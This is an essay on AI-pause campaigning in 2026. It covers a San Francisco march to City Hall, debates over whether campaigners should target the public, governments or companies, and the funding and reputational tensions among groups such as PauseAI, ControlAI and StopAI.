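On 17 September, dozens of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to Anthropic's office and then to City Hall. Africanews reports that Michaël Trazzi said industry leaders had asked the federal government to regulate AI and it had rebuffed them. His group turned to the city government instead, asking Mayor Daniel Lurie and the Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development within the city. It also invited the companies' employees to join the request.

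The organisers chose a good day to get attention, because a technology conference next to Anthropic's office had brought about 43,000 people to the city. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were among the conference's speakers.

But City Hall can do little about AI training. A week earlier, Lurie had declared a rent emergency, after the AI boom helped push rents up by more than a quarter in a year. The Business Times' *San Francisco mayor declares rent emergency amid AI housing frenzy* explains that this declaration doesn't let him bypass laws, and he described it as a way to focus city leaders' attention. A similar declaration about AI would have made news, and other cities might have copied it, but it wouldn't have stopped a training run. Lurie also has strong ties to technology executives, so he was unlikely to issue such a declaration.

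The city does control building permits. On 14 September, three days before the march, Supervisor Shamann Walton proposed a pause of about two years on approving new data centres, according to KALW's *San Francisco pushing back on data centers* (2026). Because the proposal came first, the marchers can't take credit for it. The supervisors cited water, electricity, pollution and noise. The pause would hardly affect frontier companies, which can train their models elsewhere.

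There is no record of the city declaring an AI emergency. The state government could have put more pressure on the companies because it could restrict their research. But state legislators take months to pass a bill, and Trazzi wanted someone who could act that week.

### Three views of the right order

Trazzi's choice of City Hall is part of a wider dispute about which target should come first. PauseAI would start with the public and then win over governments. It expects that as more governments adopt controls, holding out will become harder for the rest, until they can agree on a treaty. Irreplaceable also begins with the public, but aims for a federal law in 2029.

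The best reason for this order is that each gain protects the next, because a restriction that voters support is harder to reverse. But governments have sometimes acted together without a mass movement behind them. Da Rui and Fournes themselves mention the international moratorium on human cloning, which had no strong constituency. They think AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain by continuing. That is plausible, since no country expected human cloning to greatly increase its power.

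Their essay also contains a good argument against taking too long. Governments are building AI into public services and defence, and the more they depend on a company's systems, the harder it will be for them to restrict that company. If a campaign spends four years gathering voters, the government it finally persuades may have less power over the companies than when the campaign began.

Other campaigners go to whoever can act soonest. Guido Reichstadter and Trazzi began with company executives, and Trazzi later appealed to the mayor. This order makes sense for someone who expects dangerous AI by 2027, but the people who can act soonest are often unwilling, like the executives, or unable to do much, like the mayor.

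A third approach is to have an organisation ready before a sudden event, such as a serious accident. PauseAI combines this with its work on public support. It has built a first version of a rapid-response system, which it used when Anthropic released Claude Mythos. Volunteers said the message helped them explain the news to people they knew, a modest result from the system's first use.

In one scenario, PauseAI's British chapter has imagined a far larger campaign, with 10,000 dedicated volunteers when the event comes. They contact every major newspaper to get the idea of a global pause covered, and protest outside Downing Street every day until the prime minister opens negotiations. The chapter's biggest march so far drew about 300 people.

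The events of September 2026 tested how well campaigners had prepared. Stop the AI Race organised a march within days of the chief executives' calls for government action, but only dozens of people came, compared with perhaps 400 in July. The Thursday morning timing must account for some of the difference. ControlAI already had a draft ban on superintelligence, and it advised on the bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced that month. President Trump and the companies also moved quickly, agreeing a voluntary accord. Having a draft ready seems to have been more useful than being able to call a march at short notice, though neither produced a binding law.

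Campaigners who prepare for an event also can't choose which issue it will raise. After a break-in by AI agents, politicians will naturally think about computer security and emergency shutdowns, so campaigners who want a treaty have to explain why the break-in calls for one. The event may never come, or it may be too severe for anyone to recover from.

### How much time is left

In 2026 some people in the AI industry expected recursive self-improvement by 2027, while many forecasters did not expect AI that could outperform people at most work until around the middle of the century. Campaigners have time to build public support, lose an election or two and try again if the later forecasts are right, but not if the earliest are.

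Most people are unsure when dangerous AI will arrive, so they need to weigh speed against the chance of success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that organising the public first has a 20% chance of producing a strong law by 2030, provided dangerous AI hasn't arrived by then. Pressing the companies has a 5% chance of an equally good result within a year, before anyone expects dangerous AI. Someone who sees a 50% chance of dangerous AI before 2030 should still organise the public, because that has a 10% chance of working (0.5 × 20%). Pressing the companies is better only for someone who puts the chance of dangerous AI by then above 75%.

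If the quick plan had a 15% chance of working, she should switch to it once the chance of dangerous AI before 2030 passed 25%. Two campaigners can therefore agree on the forecasts and still choose different targets, because one thinks executives are easier to influence than the other does.

The quick plan can also help the slow one. If pressure on the companies won a delay that cut the chance of dangerous AI before 2030 from 50% to 40%, the slow plan's chance of success would rise from 10% to 12%. So a short pause is worth having, even if it solves nothing by itself, provided somebody uses the time to organise voters.

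### The case for specialising

Each volunteer has to choose where to spend limited time, but the movement doesn't have to choose one order, because different groups can press different targets at the same time. Da Rui and Fournes use Moyer's four roles to argue for this. In Germany, PauseAI works closely with ControlAI, and the two groups attended an event at the Bundestag together.

Specialising lets a group do things that would damage another group's work. A commenter from CeSIA wrote that PauseAI had publicly challenged Luc Julia, a prominent French AI sceptic, something an organisation like CeSIA would have found difficult. Fournes says that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected AI researchers, keeps some distance from PauseAI's campaigning to protect his position in the middle ground. This lets Bengio speak to ministers who would avoid an activist, but PauseAI loses a famous supporter.

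Experts can also help radical activists without joining them. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher and member of StopAI, went to jail for seven days in August 2026 for helping to chain OpenAI's doors shut the year before. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had given the main speech at PauseAI's Brussels conference, testified in her defence. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* notes that such support doesn't mean researchers endorse her tactics. The jury convicted her, but the trial gave Russell another place to argue that developers should have to prove their systems are safe.

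Some groups could hardly merge even if they wanted to. PauseAI forbids the blockades and other direct action that StopAI exists to organise, so a merged organisation would have to give up either the blockades or the members who object to them.

### Split money and volunteers

The drawback of specialising is that several of the groups are tiny. PauseAI has spent less than $200,000 a year on average, about 1% of what it says the Future of Life Institute spent in 2024. Fournes says ControlAI's budget is roughly ten times PauseAI's. PauseAI's British chapter costs about £100,000 a year, and the central organisation had promised to pay for it only until the end of June 2026.

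PauseAI US has three employees. A staff member commented under the essay that the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts. If American lawmakers matter most, as ControlAI's record and the location of the companies suggest, three people is a very small staff for a group that wants to organise voters across the country.

Separate groups also have to raise money separately, and donors don't always choose on merit. One prospective donor considered PauseAI US partly because it is a registered American charity and most of the money was in an account that can give only to charities. Volunteers also want to know that an organisation will last. One asked PauseAI what would happen to projects already under way if its money ran out in October.

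Da Rui and Fournes list taking money from better work among the ways PauseAI could do harm. They say PauseAI could respond by shrinking, handing work to others or merging. That is sensible, but they admit the harm is hard to detect because nobody knows what a donor would otherwise have funded.

### Contradictory demands

A politician who listens to all these groups can choose the mildest request, such as support for a conditional pause, and tell the other groups that she has already acted.

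A single group's demands can also be inconsistent. The British politicians' letter asked Google to report its safety tests promptly, which implies that Google will keep releasing models, while PauseAI wants it to stop training more capable ones. PauseAI's British chapter defends such requests as useful in themselves and as a way to gain credibility. Conservative MPs George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne signed the letter alongside all four Green MPs, and presumably far fewer politicians would have signed a call for a pause.

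The groups can reduce the confusion by agreeing on one demand for a particular event, as they did for the July march in San Francisco. This is easier for an event than for a bill, because a bill's text has to define exactly what is forbidden.

### When one group pays for another's conduct

PauseAI and PauseAI US have separate leaders, but many people don't distinguish between them. The commenter who accused the head of PauseAI US of attacking people who deal with AI companies said he would not donate to PauseAI while the two groups shared a name. He also thought da Rui and Fournes should have explained how closely the two organisations were once linked. Another commenter argued that anything either group does, good or bad, will reflect on the other despite any disclaimer.

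The reputation can help as well as hurt. The prospective donor read the American leader's posts, liked much of what she wrote, and remained open to giving. An employee of PauseAI US defended her approach, saying that people who join AI companies otherwise hear mostly praise. A style that repels people who work with the companies may attract those who think the companies are criticized too little.

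PauseAI can take its name away from its own chapters but apparently not from PauseAI US. It could rename itself, but that would be a real sacrifice because its British chapter relies on worried people finding it when they search for a way to pause AI.
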